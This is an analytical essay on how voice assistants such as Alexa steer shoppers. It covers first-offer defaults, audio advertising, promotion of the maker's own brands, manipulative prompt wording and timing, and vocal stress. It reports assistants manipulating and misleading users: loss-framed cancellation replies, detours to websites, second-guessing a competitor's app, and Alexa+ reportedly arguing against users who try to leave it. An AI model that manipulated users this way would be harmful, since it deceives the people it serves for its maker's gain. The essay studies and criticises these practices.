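Levav told Stanford Graduate School of Business that a recommendation is probably less influential once it is no longer fresh in people's minds. This loss of influence matters less for shopping by voice than for voting, because the assistant asks for a decision within seconds.

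These results seem to conflict with the snack-bar experiment, in which listeners were more reluctant to accept the offer. This is probably because listeners had to make a comparison to see the advantages of the new snack bars, but can follow a recommendation without making one. If so, a short label such as "Amazon's Choice" should work well by voice, unlike a list of specifications. The company that awards the labels would then have more influence over listeners than over readers.

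Voice may also lead people to spend more. Park, Han and Sela (2026) found in *Splurging with Alexa* that people were more likely to choose a premium option over a basic one when they used a voicebot than when they used a screen, mouse or keyboard. They suggest that listening to the voicebot and perceiving it as inflexible use up mental capacity. An upgrade with an obvious benefit may still be easy to grasp, unlike a table of nutritional values.

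Purchase records fit this pattern but are weaker evidence about the cause. *The Effect of Voice AI on Digital Commerce* reports that average weekly spending on Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, rose by 16.6% within four months among customers who adopted its voice assistant, Tmall Genie. Default picks may have contributed, but so may the convenience of ordering without a phone.

### How often shoppers take the first offer

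Mari and Algesheimer measured this with 180 students in Zurich, who each had to buy a pack of four AA batteries. The students spoke over a video call to an Amazon Echo in an otherwise empty room. The Echo ran a skill that the researchers built to imitate Alexa's shopping dialogue, with 35 real brands in random order. The skill gave every product the same description and a random price from a set of five, ranging from 4.95 to 6.95 Swiss francs. The first offer was therefore no more likely than any other to be the best.

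Even so, 108 of the students (60%) bought the first product they heard, and another 41 bought the second or third. In total, 83% bought one of the first three, so a company that controlled the order could have steered most of the purchases.

Of the 72 shoppers who declined the first offer, 31 also declined the second and third. This works out at roughly a one-in-three chance of accepting each of those later offers, compared with 60% for the first. A plausible explanation is that the shoppers who will accept almost any offer had already bought their batteries.

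The researchers also tried to change how much people trusted the assistant. Before shopping, one group read a favourable consumer report about voice assistants, a second read a critical report, and a third read nothing.

| Report read before shopping | Trust in the assistant (1 to 7) | Average number of offers heard | Bought the first product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.13 | 1.65 | 73% |
| Favourable | 4.66 | 1.93 | 60% |
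| Critical | 3.62 | 2.51 | 47% |

Mari and Algesheimer conclude that trust makes people more likely to accept the default. The table supports this only in part. People who read no report accepted the first offer most often, although they trusted the assistant less than those who read the favourable report. Of those who read a report, 36 people accepted the first offer after the favourable one and 28 after the critical one, a difference that could easily be chance. The clearest difference is between no report and the critical one, so a warning seems to have made people listen to more offers. Mari and Algesheimer suspect that the group without a report was paying less attention and thinking "yeah, whatever".

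That attitude is reasonable for batteries. Someone who heard the middle price, 5.95 francs, would save an average of only 0.30 francs by listening to one more offer, even if she could go back to the first. The students also received a fixed payment and could collect the batteries afterwards, so they apparently had little reason to care about the price. Two-thirds of them had never used a home voice assistant. Nobody shopped on a screen for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the 60% was due to voice.

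In the 2025 experiment by Mari and colleagues, 484 people used a similar skill to buy batteries. The researchers set the first offer, randomly assigning each person to hear either Amazon Basics, one of Amazon's own brands, or Duracell, at either 4.95 or 6.95 francs. Later offers were drawn at random. Half of the participants took the first offer. People were more likely to buy whichever brand they heard first, and more likely to pay the higher price if they heard it first. Because of the random assignment, this is good evidence that the choice of default changed what people bought.

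Shoppers paid an average of 5.92 francs when Amazon Basics came first and 5.81 when Duracell did. With about 240 people in each group and prices spread over two francs, that difference could well be chance, though Mari and colleagues present it as extra revenue for the retailer.

Familiar brands also had an advantage. About 68% of the people who took the first offer already knew the brand they bought, compared with 32% of those who chose a later one. The study's design accounts for some of this gap, since the first offer was always a well-known brand and the later ones came from a list of 35.

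### Whether the first or the last option wins

Survey researchers, by contrast, have traditionally expected people who hear a list to favour the last item, because it is freshest in their memory when they answer. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, checked this against 548 experiments in telephone surveys by the polling company Gallup, each of which varied the order of two possible answers. When the order affected the answers, it usually favoured the last option.

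According to the abstract of *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, the advantage was most common when the question was hard to understand, especially among people with the least education. It was also more common when the answer choices were full sentences instead of short phrases, when they were not mutually exclusive, and when many other questions had come before.

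These findings apply to an assistant that reads out a list and then asks for a choice. The order probably matters little when Alexa+ names two well-known films, but if it describes two subscription plans in long sentences, each with its own fees and exceptions, shoppers may be more likely to choose the second. Shopping differs from answering a poll, though, because shoppers often know what they like and can ask to hear the options again.

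The battery dialogue works differently because it asks for a decision after each product. Most people never heard a second option, so they had no other product to remember and compare with the first. It was also the last product they had heard when they said yes. The strong preference for the first product in Zurich is therefore consistent with an advantage for the last option in surveys. For a company that wants to sell a particular product, offering it first and asking for an immediate answer looks safer than putting it last in a list. The last position seems to help mainly when the options are hard to follow.

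### Amazon's figure for Fire TV

On August 19, 2026, Amazon announced that customers using Alexa+ on Fire TV were picking Alexa's top recommendation "over 40% more" than they had with the original Alexa. Fire TV is Amazon's range of streaming devices and the software that runs on them and on some televisions. The same day, Amazon made Alexa+ available at no extra cost on all compatible Fire TV devices in the United States.

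As Rijo points out, Amazon did not give the starting rate, the period or the method. The 40% is a relative increase, not the share of viewers who accept the top recommendation, and without a starting rate it could describe very different behaviour. Amazon's wording also does not make clear whether it counted the share of searches that ended with the top pick or the total number of such picks. Amazon reports that customers have nearly twice as many conversations with Alexa+ on Fire TV as they had with the original, so the total could have risen through heavier use alone.

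| What "40% more" could mean | Original Alexa | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|
| A higher share of searches, from a low base | 10% | 14% |
| A higher share of searches, from a high base | 50% | 70% |
| More picks in total, if searches doubled | 10 of 100 (10%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |

On the first reading, six out of seven searches still end with something other than the top recommendation. On the second, most searches end with the assistant's first suggestion. On the third, viewers have become less likely to accept that suggestion. The third reading is less natural, and many of the additional conversations are about lights, weather or sports scores instead of films, but Amazon's announcement does not rule it out.

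Even if the share did rise, viewers may not have become more deferential. Suppose they accept the top recommendation only when it is the film they would have chosen from a full list. If the old software put that film first in 30% of searches and the new software does so in 42%, acceptance rises by 40%. Viewers would be better off and no more deferential. Amazon itself gives this explanation, saying that the recommendations have become smarter. Alexa+ also lets people refine a request with "something newer" or "with a female lead", which should bring the recommendations closer to what they want.

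The mix of users may also have changed. Rijo reports that, before August 19, Americans without Prime had to pay a monthly fee for Alexa+, so most early users were probably Prime members. Prime members can watch much of Amazon's own catalogue without paying again, and that alone could have led them to accept more of Alexa+'s suggestions.

Amazon could separate these explanations by swapping the first and second titles in a small random share of searches. Viewers would mostly keep choosing the same film if the quality of the recommendation explained their choice, and would switch to whichever film came first if its position did. Because Fire TV users can see the results on their televisions, the test would still reveal little about how people choose when they only hear the options.

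### Advertising in the assistant's answers

A product's position matters more to users when someone can pay for that position. Amazon began adding ads to product conversations with Alexa+ in August 2025. According to Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025), customers who ask for recommendations may get a mix of sponsored and "organic" (unpaid) options. At first, these mixed results appeared only on the Echo Show, which has a screen.

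Films and television followed in October. Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests entertainment content discovery through conversational AI* (2025) gives the example of a customer who says "show me comedy movies" and sees, next to the organic results, a sponsored tile for a channel she can subscribe to by voice or touch. In June 2026, Amazon began letting advertisers book such tiles without going through its sales staff, according to Amazon Ads' *Self Service Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+* (2026).

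Some of these advertisements no longer need a screen. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) lists an audio version of its conversational ads, which "introduce brand messaging into personalized, natural dialogue" on Alexa devices. Amazon automatically enrols advertisers that already run sponsored campaigns. A company that paid to appear in Amazon's search results can therefore be advertised in a conversation with Alexa without having planned a voice campaign.

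Amazon went further later that month with ads that lead from a suggestion to a purchase in one conversation. In an example from Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026), someone asks an Echo Show for dinner ideas on a Friday night and sees an ad for the pizza chain Papa Johns. When she starts an order, Alexa asks if she wants a large pepperoni, based on her favourite toppings from past conversations.

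This example combines two separate influences. Papa Johns paid to appear when she asked for ideas, and Alexa then used her history to fill in the order. The pepperoni may be what she wants, and she can see that Papa Johns is advertising. But she can't tell from a well-chosen topping whether this was the best restaurant for her. Because the suggestion is personal, she may credit the restaurant for it.

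An on-screen label such as "Sponsored" can stay next to the product while the customer decides, but a spoken label lasts only a moment, and someone chopping onions may miss it. In these announcements, Amazon tells advertisers where their ads will appear but doesn't explain what words, if any, identify an audio suggestion as an ad. The battery experiments included no paid offers, so they can't show whether listeners would notice a spoken ad label or choose differently because of it.

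The effect of the advertising is also hard to judge from Amazon's figures. Amazon says that adding a conversational prompt to one type of brand ad increases conversions, such as purchases, by 6%. These prompts appear on screens in its shop, and customers tap them to start a conversation with the assistant, so the figure doesn't measure how many people buy something because they heard an ad. MediaPost's *Amazon Brings Voice Assistant To The Web, Expanding Ad Reach* lists two further formats, voice suggestions introduced with "by the way" and self-promotional ads.

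### Own services and own brands

An assistant's maker can also favour its own products without selling any advertising. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, opened an inquiry into connected consumer devices in July 2020 and gathered responses from more than 200 companies. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2022) reports that Apple, Amazon and Google generally set their own music services as the default on their smart speakers. The leading assistants also sent users to their makers' own podcasts, books, video or shopping, where the makers offered them.

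To reach a competitor, the user typically had to add its name to the request, as in "listen to song x on service y". Few people seem to do this. One company told the Commission that users "seldom include brands in their commands" and that generic searches for music channels therefore went to the preferred app. A phone at least shows an icon for the competing app, but someone who says "play some jazz" to a speaker may well not notice that they are also choosing a music service.

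If an assistant's maker has no service of its own in a category, it may send users to a partner. The reasons for choosing a partner are often unclear, even to the partner. One company told the Commission it was chosen through a competitive selection process. Another said the assistant's maker had contacted it, but it didn't know what criteria the maker had used.

Some companies described flat fees or a share of revenue in return for having their apps preinstalled on devices, and some agreements about prominent placement also involved payment. Most of the comments on prominence concerned video services, particularly on smart televisions. One respondent suspected that a platform could link certain search terms to its own content so that the content ranked higher, but the Commission had not established this. Many companies complained that the makers of the leading assistants do not disclose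 the rules that determine which voice apps users can find.

Many of the respondents compete with Amazon, Apple and Google or depend on their devices, which weakens this evidence. Other companies defended the practices as "standard and legitimate" and pointed out that users can change the default in the settings or name another service. Preinstallation can also help a little-known service find an audience. Critics replied that alternatives often require extra steps to link accounts and work noticeably worse. The European Commission's *Final report* (2022) acknowledged that defaults can be convenient and described the problems as potential concerns. It did not find that any company had broken the law, but it left open the possibility of investigating individual cases.

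Mari and colleagues cite evidence that Alexa recommends Amazon's own brands more often than national brands when shoppers name only a product category. This could be Amazon favoring its own products, but Amazon Basics batteries are also popular, with nearly a third of the online battery market according to a 2018 report that Mari and colleagues cite. A ranking based on past sales might put them first even if it ignored who owned the brand. Earlier recommendations may have increased those sales, though, so the two explanations are hard to separate from outside the company. A fair audit would compare products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times, and check whether Amazon's ownership still raised a product's chance of being recommended first.

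### The case for short lists

Amazon argues that short lists save people effort. In its Fire TV announcement, it contrasts Alexa+ with scrolling through a "seemingly endless amount of content" and says the assistant has helped customers find tens of millions of films, shows and sports programmes. The research on memory supports the argument, since listeners have trouble comparing even a few options.

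Shoppers may also like short searches. In both battery experiments, people who heard fewer offers were more satisfied with their decision, and in the 2025 experiment they were also more willing to delegate future shopping to the assistant. But participants chose when to stop. Someone who liked the first offer would stop early and report being satisfied, while someone who disliked it would keep listening and might never hear anything better. To find out whether short lists make people happier, researchers would have to assign the number of offers at random.

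Amazon says shoppers using Alexa for Shopping can look beyond the first offer by comparing products or asking for up to a year of price history. These tools could correct some of the problems with spoken offers, particularly for repeat purchases, but they mostly help people who already suspect the default may not be the best choice.

Spoken answers have to be brief, so an assistant offers only one or a few products. The need for brevity doesn't justify ranking a product higher because its seller paid or because the assistant's maker owns the brand.

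## How the wording and timing of spoken prompts steer decisions

After an assistant chooses a product or an action, it usually asks the user a question, such as whether to place the order, renew the subscription or open the app. The company writes that question and decides when the device asks it. The wording and the timing can each favour one answer, even if every word is true and the user knows all the options.

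### Wording that favours one answer

Framing means presenting the same options with different words or emphasis so that one looks better. Suppose the woman who orders coffee pods has a subscription that brings her two boxes a month at $9 each, when a single box costs $10. If she asks to cancel, the assistant could make cancelling sound like a loss by replying that she will lose her discount of a dollar a box, or like a saving by replying that she will stop spending $18 a month. Both replies are true. Loss framing relies on people's tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The assistant would be more neutral if it told her that two boxes cost $18 a month with the subscription and $20 without it, and then asked her to confirm.

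Owens and colleagues describe a loss-framed reply based on one they had observed. When a user asks to cancel a premium membership, the assistant lists the benefits and explains that saying "nevermind" will keep them, then tells the user what to say to cancel. The reply is 33 words long, so at 150 words a minute the user waits about ten seconds to hear how to cancel. Although the user has already asked to cancel, doing so takes another seven words, compared with one to keep the membership.

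The table paraphrases this exchange and four others from the same paper, with a more neutral reply beside each.

| What the user asks for | Steering reply | More neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| To cancel a premium membership | Lists the benefits, then says how to keep them, then how to cancel | Says the benefits will end in ten days, asks if the user is sure, and cancels on a "yes" |
| To cancel a subscription | Sends the user to the website | Cancels, gives the date, and mentions the website in case it was a mistake |
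| A list of installed apps | Suggests a popular app to try | Names the three installed apps |
| To open a weather app | Says the assistant can answer weather questions without "that app" and asks if the user is sure | Opens the app |
| To open an app called "Good Night" | Opens an app with a similar but longer name | Opens the app the user named |

Owens and colleagues classify four of these steering replies as deceptive, but not the loss-framed reply. That reply contains nothing false, and a patient listener can still cancel.

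In the exchange about installed apps, the assistant answers a different question from the one the user asked. When the user rephrases it, the assistant lists app categories. Someone who wanted to know what was on the speaker, perhaps to remove something, is instead offered more apps to install. This may be poor software rather than a sales tactic, but the user can't tell which. The weather reply is more pointed because it makes the user answer an extra question before reaching a competitor's app. That is a small nuisance, but it adds up because people check the weather every day.

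Alexa+ users have reported a similar problem. Around January 2026, Amazon began moving Prime members to Alexa+ automatically and told them they could go back by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, a handful of Reddit users said the assistant responded by explaining or defending the benefits of the upgrade. These posts are weak evidence. A language model could also produce such a reply without anyone at Amazon having written it, though the effect on the person trying to leave would be the same.

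Designers also decide how users can refuse. Kowalczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Dark Patterns in Home IoT Devices*, use the term "nonpermanent opt-out" for a question that allows "yes" or "not now" but not "never". They found at least one on six of the seven smart speakers they examined, counting questions on the speakers' screens and phone apps as well as spoken ones. A person who is asked every week has to say "not now" 52 times a year to avoid giving the company the one "yes" it needs.

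### Joining by voice, cancelling on a website

When a voice assistant sends people to a website to cancel a subscription, the company benefits even if everyone who wants to cancel eventually does. Someone cooking dinner has to remember to cancel when she is next at a computer, and she may be charged another monthly fee before then. Hard-to-cancel subscriptions have led to court cases, but most extra steps like this are too small to attract a regulator's attention.

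A detour can have a practical purpose, because speech recognition makes mistakes and a child or guest could cancel a membership that someone else pays for. But they could also start one if the speaker lets people join by voice, as it did with Prime in 2022. If speech is reliable enough to start a recurring charge, it seems reliable enough to end one. In the neutral reply in the table, the assistant deals with mistakes by cancelling first and then telling the user where to undo it.

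Detours are common on smart speakers. Kowalczyk and colleagues counted a detour whenever a device sent them, without warning, to an app or website for something they could reasonably have expected to do on the device itself. Six of the seven speakers in their study did this, as did a Fire TV, which had earlier prompted them to register for Prime.

They also looked for subscriptions that people could not cancel on the device or in its app, and found no clear case, although most of the devices had no subscription to cancel. They first put cameras and doorbells from Ring, an Amazon company, in this category, but removed them after learning that deleting the whole Ring account would also end the subscription. That decision is generous to Ring, since few people would delete an account to stop one payment.

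When a voice assistant sends people to a screen, those who cannot easily see it are the most disadvantaged. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, points out that many voice apps in India just add speech to an app that otherwise works by touch. Blind users cannot navigate these apps by voice alone, and some privacy policies exist only as text.

### Speech that nobody asked for

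A notification sound can get the user to start the conversation. In another exchange described by Owens and colleagues, the speaker plays a sound, the user asks what it was, and the assistant explains that there are unread notifications and asks whether to read them. Because the user asked about the sound, the assistant's offer seems like part of the answer. In the version they classify as honest, the user asks for the time, and the assistant answers, then mentions the notifications.

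The two differ less than their labels suggest, because the honest version also adds something the user didn't ask for. The sound even has an advantage, since it doesn't interrupt a conversation with speech. But it is harder to ignore than a light on the device, and nobody can tell whether the message is urgent without asking.

Alexa makes its "by the way" suggestions after completing a request. Livingetc's *How to Stop Alexa Suggestions* gives the example of someone who sets a ten-minute timer and then hears an unrelated remark about what else Alexa can do. The Verge's *Alexa is nagging you more because Amazon knows you don’t care* (2021) attributed the suggestions to users' lack of interest in Alexa's newer features.

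Placing a suggestion right after a timer confirmation helps whoever wrote it, because the user is already listening to hear that the timer is running. She can't tell from "by the way" whether useful information or an advertisement will follow, so she has to keep listening. She can interrupt the device, but only after she has heard enough to know that she wants to.

Some suggestions are direct sales offers. A participant in the survey by Owens and colleagues recalled that when they asked Alexa about the best grill cleaner, it named a brand Amazon had in stock, gave the price and offered to order it. Another described using an app to play soothing sounds in their son's bedroom. After an update made playing two sounds at once a paid feature, the app kept asking whether the family wanted to subscribe.

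Users can turn off some of these suggestions. Tom's Guide's *By the way, did you know Alexa's annoying suggestions can be turned off?* reports that, according to Amazon, the command "Alexa, stop by the way" permanently ends the follow-up suggestions. The command doesn't affect other notifications, which have their own settings in the app. Few people would guess the command. One survey participant had turned on Alexa's "brief mode" hoping for shorter answers, but still heard the suggestions.

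Amazon may lose customers who are annoyed by Alexa's suggestions. Schmid (2026), in *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices*, lists suggestions that amount to "thinly veiled ads" as one reason, but does not measure how many people left because of them. Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) reports that one user complained of being "flooded with ads" after going back from Alexa+ to the original Alexa. That is one person's account, and the timing could be a coincidence.

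Other conversations begin with a trigger the user has set up in Alexa or Google Assistant, such as a fixed time or the sound of a baby crying. These prompts are the least troubling kind because the user chose the trigger in advance.

### When people are willing to listen

*Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examines when a smart speaker can interrupt people without annoying them. The researchers put a custom-built speaker in each of 20 shared university dormitory rooms for a week. It asked, "Is now a good time to talk?" at random times and when its camera detected movement. The 40 residents answered yes or no and explained why, giving 3,572 answers, or about 13 per person per day.

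Their answers depended on how busy they were, their mood, whether they were free to listen and speak, and what the roommate was doing. It also mattered whether they were coming in, going out or switching activities. A smart speaker with no information about the room would not detect most of this.

Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding User Perceptions of Proactive Smart Speakers*, modified a Google Home so that it started conversations, and tested it with 13 people for three weeks. Boredom and mood were related to how available people said they were. A machine-learning model predicted with 71.6% accuracy whether they would respond. That figure means little unless we know how often people responded overall. If they answered seven prompts in ten, a program that always predicted a response would be 70% accurate.

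A company could use such predictions to leave people alone or to sell them things. Bored people are probably easier to reach, so a quiet evening may be a good time to remind someone of tomorrow's appointment or to offer them another streaming channel. The offer becomes manipulative, in the sense used earlier, if the company picks that moment because people are less likely to think the offer through.

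Research on interruptions also helps explain why "by the way" suggestions irritate people. ADAPT Centre's *Be Proactive! The Future of Voice Assistants?* describes "breakpoints", natural pauses such as the end of one part of a task, when an interruption is less distracting. A suggestion after a timer request comes at a breakpoint in the conversation, but the person is often in the middle of cooking, so it may interrupt the task they care about at the worst moment.

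Finding better moments to speak requires more monitoring. *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* (Miksik, Munasinghe and colleagues, 2020) presents a prototype that interprets its surroundings and decides whether to speak, so that it can offer the right information at the right time without being asked. To avoid interrupting an argument, for example, a smart speaker has to detect that one is happening. People seem aware of this trade-off. In *May I Interrupt?*, an online survey about eight situations in which a speaker talks first, participants' ratings were surprisingly positive, but people also raised concerns about privacy. However, they were rating descriptions, and a real device can become tiresome when it interrupts repeatedly.

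These studies measured whether people would talk or liked the idea of talking, not what they would agree to while busy. Cha and colleagues left out any particular service so that opinions about it would not affect the answers. The shopping experiments described earlier offer mixed clues, because listeners followed recommendations more readily than readers did but also put off decisions more often.

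A busy person may give whatever answer ends the conversation fastest. If so, wording and timing reinforce each other. In the loss-framed cancellation, the fastest answer is "nevermind", which keeps the membership. An experiment could test this by making people the same offer either during a demanding task or after it, varying whether "yes" or "no" is the quicker answer, and letting everyone reverse their decision the next day. If many of the busy people did so, that would suggest they had agreed only to get back to their task.

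### Little time to reply

Spoken questions also come with a time limit. In the shopping dialogue described earlier, people had about eight seconds to respond. On a web page, they could have checked their bank balance or asked someone else in the house before answering the same question.

The effect of the deadline depends on what the assistant does if nobody answers. When silence means "no", as it should for a purchase, a short deadline protects people who are distracted or have left the room. A short deadline becomes a problem when silence means "yes". If the assistant says, "I'll renew your coffee subscription unless you tell me to stop," a customer who doesn't hear it over a running tap will renew without knowing.

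Longer conversations put people under pressure because users usually can't pause partway or go back without starting again. The Centre for Internet and Society warns that this pressure can lead people to give outside apps permission to use their data. Its example of a one-way process is the set-up of Google's assistant, which nudges people to sign in to a Google account. Signing in gives the assistant access to their web activity and location history. They can change this later in the settings, but the set-up makes it easy to move on without looking.

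The same organisation suggests that the assistant tell users where they are in the conversation. Saying "Two more questions, and you can go back at any time" would take about four seconds. Some users would prefer to leave the conversation altogether. One survey participant wanted the weather app to open at once and any message about alternatives to go to the phone to be read later.

One study participant described an Alexa app that would not close until the user responded to its suggestion to subscribe. However, Owens and colleagues acknowledge that because speech presents one thing at a time, it could be easier to pay attention to than a cluttered screen.

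### How users judged the exchanges

Owens and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary users object to this kind of steering. In May 2022, they surveyed 93 American smart-speaker users recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They wrote 12 scenarios, six they considered deceptive and six they considered honest, and showed each person three at random. Participants read the user's lines aloud and played a recording of the assistant's replies. Then they rated how problematic and how realistic each exchange was on five-point scales and explained their ratings.

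Participants called the deceptive scenarios problematic in 41% of responses and unproblematic in 44%, and were neutral in the rest. For the honest scenarios, the figures were 8% and 85%. Ratings varied widely between scenarios, each of which had 20 to 25 ratings.

| Deceptive version, compared with honest version | Deceptive: problematic | Deceptive: unproblematic | Honest: problematic | Honest: unproblematic |
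|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website detour, compared with cancelling by voice | 39% | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| App suggestions, compared with the list requested | 71% | 29% | 8% | 92% |
| Notification sound, compared with a spoken mention after the time | 8% | 75% | 5% | 86% |
| App with a similar name, compared with the right app | 35% | 55% | 9% | 83% |
| Questioning the choice of weather app, compared with opening it | 52% | 36% | 0% | 100% |
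| Loss-framed cancellation with the last part spoken quietly, compared with normal volume | 38% | 38% | 25% | 50% |

People objected most when the assistant failed to do what they had asked, and they hardly minded the notification sound. With the sound included, more responses to the deceptive scenarios were "unproblematic" than "problematic". Without it, 47% were "problematic" and 38% "unproblematic". Participants may have failed to see a trick in the sound, but it is at least as likely that there was little to object to.

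The researchers labelled the loss-framed cancellation at normal volume honest, yet a quarter of the people who heard it found it problematic. It received six of the 11 "problematic" ratings given to all the scenarios labelled honest. Nobody objected to the other spoken cancellation, which also mentioned that benefits would end. That version gave a date and then asked a simple question, so the mention of a loss was useful information rather than an obstacle.

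### Why people passed over the deceptive exchanges

The written comments suggest that some people missed the trick, while others noticed it but thought it was normal. One participant received the wrong "Good Night" app and called it a typical interaction. One person said the loss-framed cancellation was a bit like having a company employee in the house, but added that companies do the same online.

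Some participants found the steering helpful. One thought the reply about the weather app was just offering another option. Others didn't seem to realise that the software could work differently. One person wrote that the assistant "isn't going to cancel the subscription itself", as if this were a technical limit rather than the company's decision.

People may object less to assistant behavior that is familiar. Participants who thought a scenario was realistic were less likely to find it problematic, even after the researchers adjusted for whether it was deceptive. They rated the deceptive scenarios as realistic 79% of the time, so many had probably heard something similar at home. Participants who said an assistant had tried to trick them before were more critical.

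When asked directly about attempts to "trick, manipulate, or deceive", 22 of the 93 participants reported such an experience. That wording may have prompted some people to reinterpret ordinary annoyances as manipulation. The question may also have missed people who blame themselves or the technology. One participant blamed bad answers on having asked in the wrong way, and others described their assistants as buggy or still new.

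The survey measured opinions about scenarios, not changes in behaviour. Participants had no actual membership at stake, so the study can't show how many would have given up on cancelling or switched to the assistant's own weather service. It also can't show how often people overlook such steering in daily life. They may overlook it more often at home, where nobody asks them to look for problems.

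### Deceptive patterns in real home devices

Kowalczyk and colleagues examined 57 internet-connected home devices, from light bulbs to a fridge, in a laboratory furnished like a studio apartment. They reset each device, set it up with a new account where needed, and used it according to a script. They recorded about 20 hours of video, then marked every deceptive pattern they saw.

The researchers found at least three different patterns on every device. Speakers had the most instances of any device type, with a median of 38, but the count ranged from 5 on Apple's HomePod Mini to 38 on the Echo Dot and 75 on the Echo Show 5. Longer recordings tended to contain more patterns, and the researchers spent 48 minutes on the Echo Dot and only 31 on the HomePod Mini. The Echo Dot still had about five times as many instances per minute.

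The gap suggests that manufacturers choose to do much of this steering and that selling a speaker doesn't require it. Seven devices, mostly speakers, needed a phone app only for set-up. Five of them made unprompted suggestions, and five promoted the manufacturer's own services.

Kowalczyk and colleagues found very few of the patterns in speech. Most were on screens, such as buttons that made one choice stand out and boxes ticked in advance. The researchers think this is partly because they looked at only a few speakers and paid less attention to voice. A speaker with 38 patterns may therefore have most of them in its phone app.

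The counts are also approximate. Two researchers who independently marked the same recordings agreed only moderately on how many patterns there were. The study counts a small irritation the same as a serious trap. Because the researchers used each device only briefly, they would have missed anything that appears only after months of use, when repeated suggestions are likely to be most wearing.

### What designers and users say

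Mildner and colleagues interviewed eight researchers, nine people in the industry and ten frequent users, for about 42 minutes on average. They based their questions about voice assistants and text chatbots on five characteristics of deceptive design, such as hiding information or making one option harder to choose than another.

Their interviews suggest that some of the steering comes from a real design problem. One industry manager said that telling users what an assistant can and can't do is "one of the most difficult problems". Industry interviewees also complained that speech has no agreed guidelines, unlike websites, where most people recognise the menu icon.

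Users said they had to learn the right phrases by trial and error. One had a severely disabled friend who couldn't use an assistant because she couldn't remember the commands. Such users have little chance of discovering an unadvertised phrase that cancels a subscription or turns off suggestions. An industry interviewee said privacy information was also buried three or four menus deep in an app.

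Users blamed interfaces that were hard to navigate, while people in the industry thought users were not making full use of what their devices could do. If designers believe this, they see "by the way" suggestions as a service, even though a user who only wanted a timer hears them as advertisements.

Mildner and colleagues recommend narrowing the gap between what users expect and what the assistant can do. They suggest designers ask, for instance, whether the assistant is truthful about its abilities and gives users enough information to use all of them. This would help with the installed-apps exchange, but less with the website detour, where the assistant is clear about what it won't do. Mildner and colleagues concede that their framework can't deal with bad intentions. The study had 27 interviewees, some recruited through the researchers' professional networks, so it is better at identifying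 problems than at measuring how common they are.

### Helpful prompts

Some unprompted speech is useful. Cha and colleagues describe a speaker that reminds older people to take their medicine, and an Alexa feature that suggests locking the door when the user says "goodnight". An assistant also has to speak first to warn someone that a smoke alarm is going off.

In a less urgent case, a speaker connected to the heating might try to save energy by saying, "The living-room window is open and the heating is on. Shall I turn it down?" The user can check both facts, understand the reason and refuse with one word. This is persuasion, even though the company chose the wording and timing.

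However, a good purpose doesn't make every method acceptable. If the assistant announced that the heating would go down unless someone objected within five seconds, it would save energy partly because some people weren't listening. Falsely claiming that all the neighbours had turned theirs down would be deceptive. Loss framing is harder to judge. "You'll spend about three dollars heating the garden tonight" emphasises a loss, but if the figure is right, it also gives the user a reason to act.

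A commercial interest doesn't by itself make a prompt manipulative. A customer who has asked to be told when her coffee gets cheaper will welcome the announcement. The same announcement is more doubtful if she never asked for it and the assistant leaves out that a competing brand is cheaper still. If an electricity company pays for a heating suggestion because it wants to reduce demand at certain hours, the assistant should tell the user, since this might affect how she weighs the advice.

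*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) summarises earlier research in which proactive assistants preserved users' control better when they asked, confirmed or explained before acting. It adds that people's expectations change as they live with a device, so one fixed rule for everyone won't work. A new user may like hearing about features that a long-standing user has already refused many times. An assistant that remembered refusals and stopped suggesting those features would address much of this difference.

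Even a series of honest, useful prompts can be one-sided. An assistant that mentions a discount on coffee could also mention that the customer hasn't used her music subscription for three months and offer to cancel it. To check whether prompts are one-sided, an auditor could record the suggestions an assistant makes unprompted in a household over a few months and count how many would cost the company money if the customer said yes.

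## How the sound of the voice changes choices

If the assistant tells the woman in the kitchen that "the dark roast is nine dollars and the house blend is eight", it can stress both names equally, or linger on "dark roast" and hurry through "house blend". The words are the same either way, so someone who checked a transcript would find nothing wrong.

### What speech synthesis controls

*Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) used a speech synthesis system with three parts. A text-analysis program converts the sentence into phonemes, the smallest sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the last sounds in "bad" and "bat". A neural network then predicts how long each phoneme should last and produces a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. A second network, called a vocoder, turns this chart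 into sound.

The system predicts a length for every phoneme, so a designer can change the length of one word without changing the rest of the sentence. For example, the system might give the "b" in "bat" two slices of time, the vowel four and the "t" one. If the designer doubles these numbers, the word lasts twice as long. Other systems let designers adjust the pitch and loudness of chosen words in a similar way.

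Designers also choose features of the whole voice, including its average pitch, how much the pitch varies, the pace, the pauses and how natural it sounds. Older "concatenative" voices, which join pieces of recorded speech, tend to sound flatter and more mechanical than "neural" voices, which neural networks generate.

### How a sound could affect a decision

A stressed word stands out from the words around it. According to research that Leschanowsky and colleagues cite, English speakers stress a word mainly by making it louder or longer, and a synthetic voice can do so just by lengthening it. If the assistant draws out "dark roast", the woman may remember that name better or take the stress as a hint that she should choose it.

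The voice can also make some facts easier to take in than others. People seem to recall speech best at a moderate pace of about 180 words a minute. Listeners may not remember a price spoken much faster than that, and the earlier shopping experiments showed how much trouble they already have comparing options. The woman might choose the nine-dollar box simply because she didn't catch that the other one costs eight.

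A third possibility is that people's choices are affected by how much they like the voice. People often judge something by the feeling it gives them, a shortcut that psychologists call the affect heuristic. Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, suggest that a pleasant voice can make the food it describes more appealing, particularly when people don't care enough about the choice to think it through.

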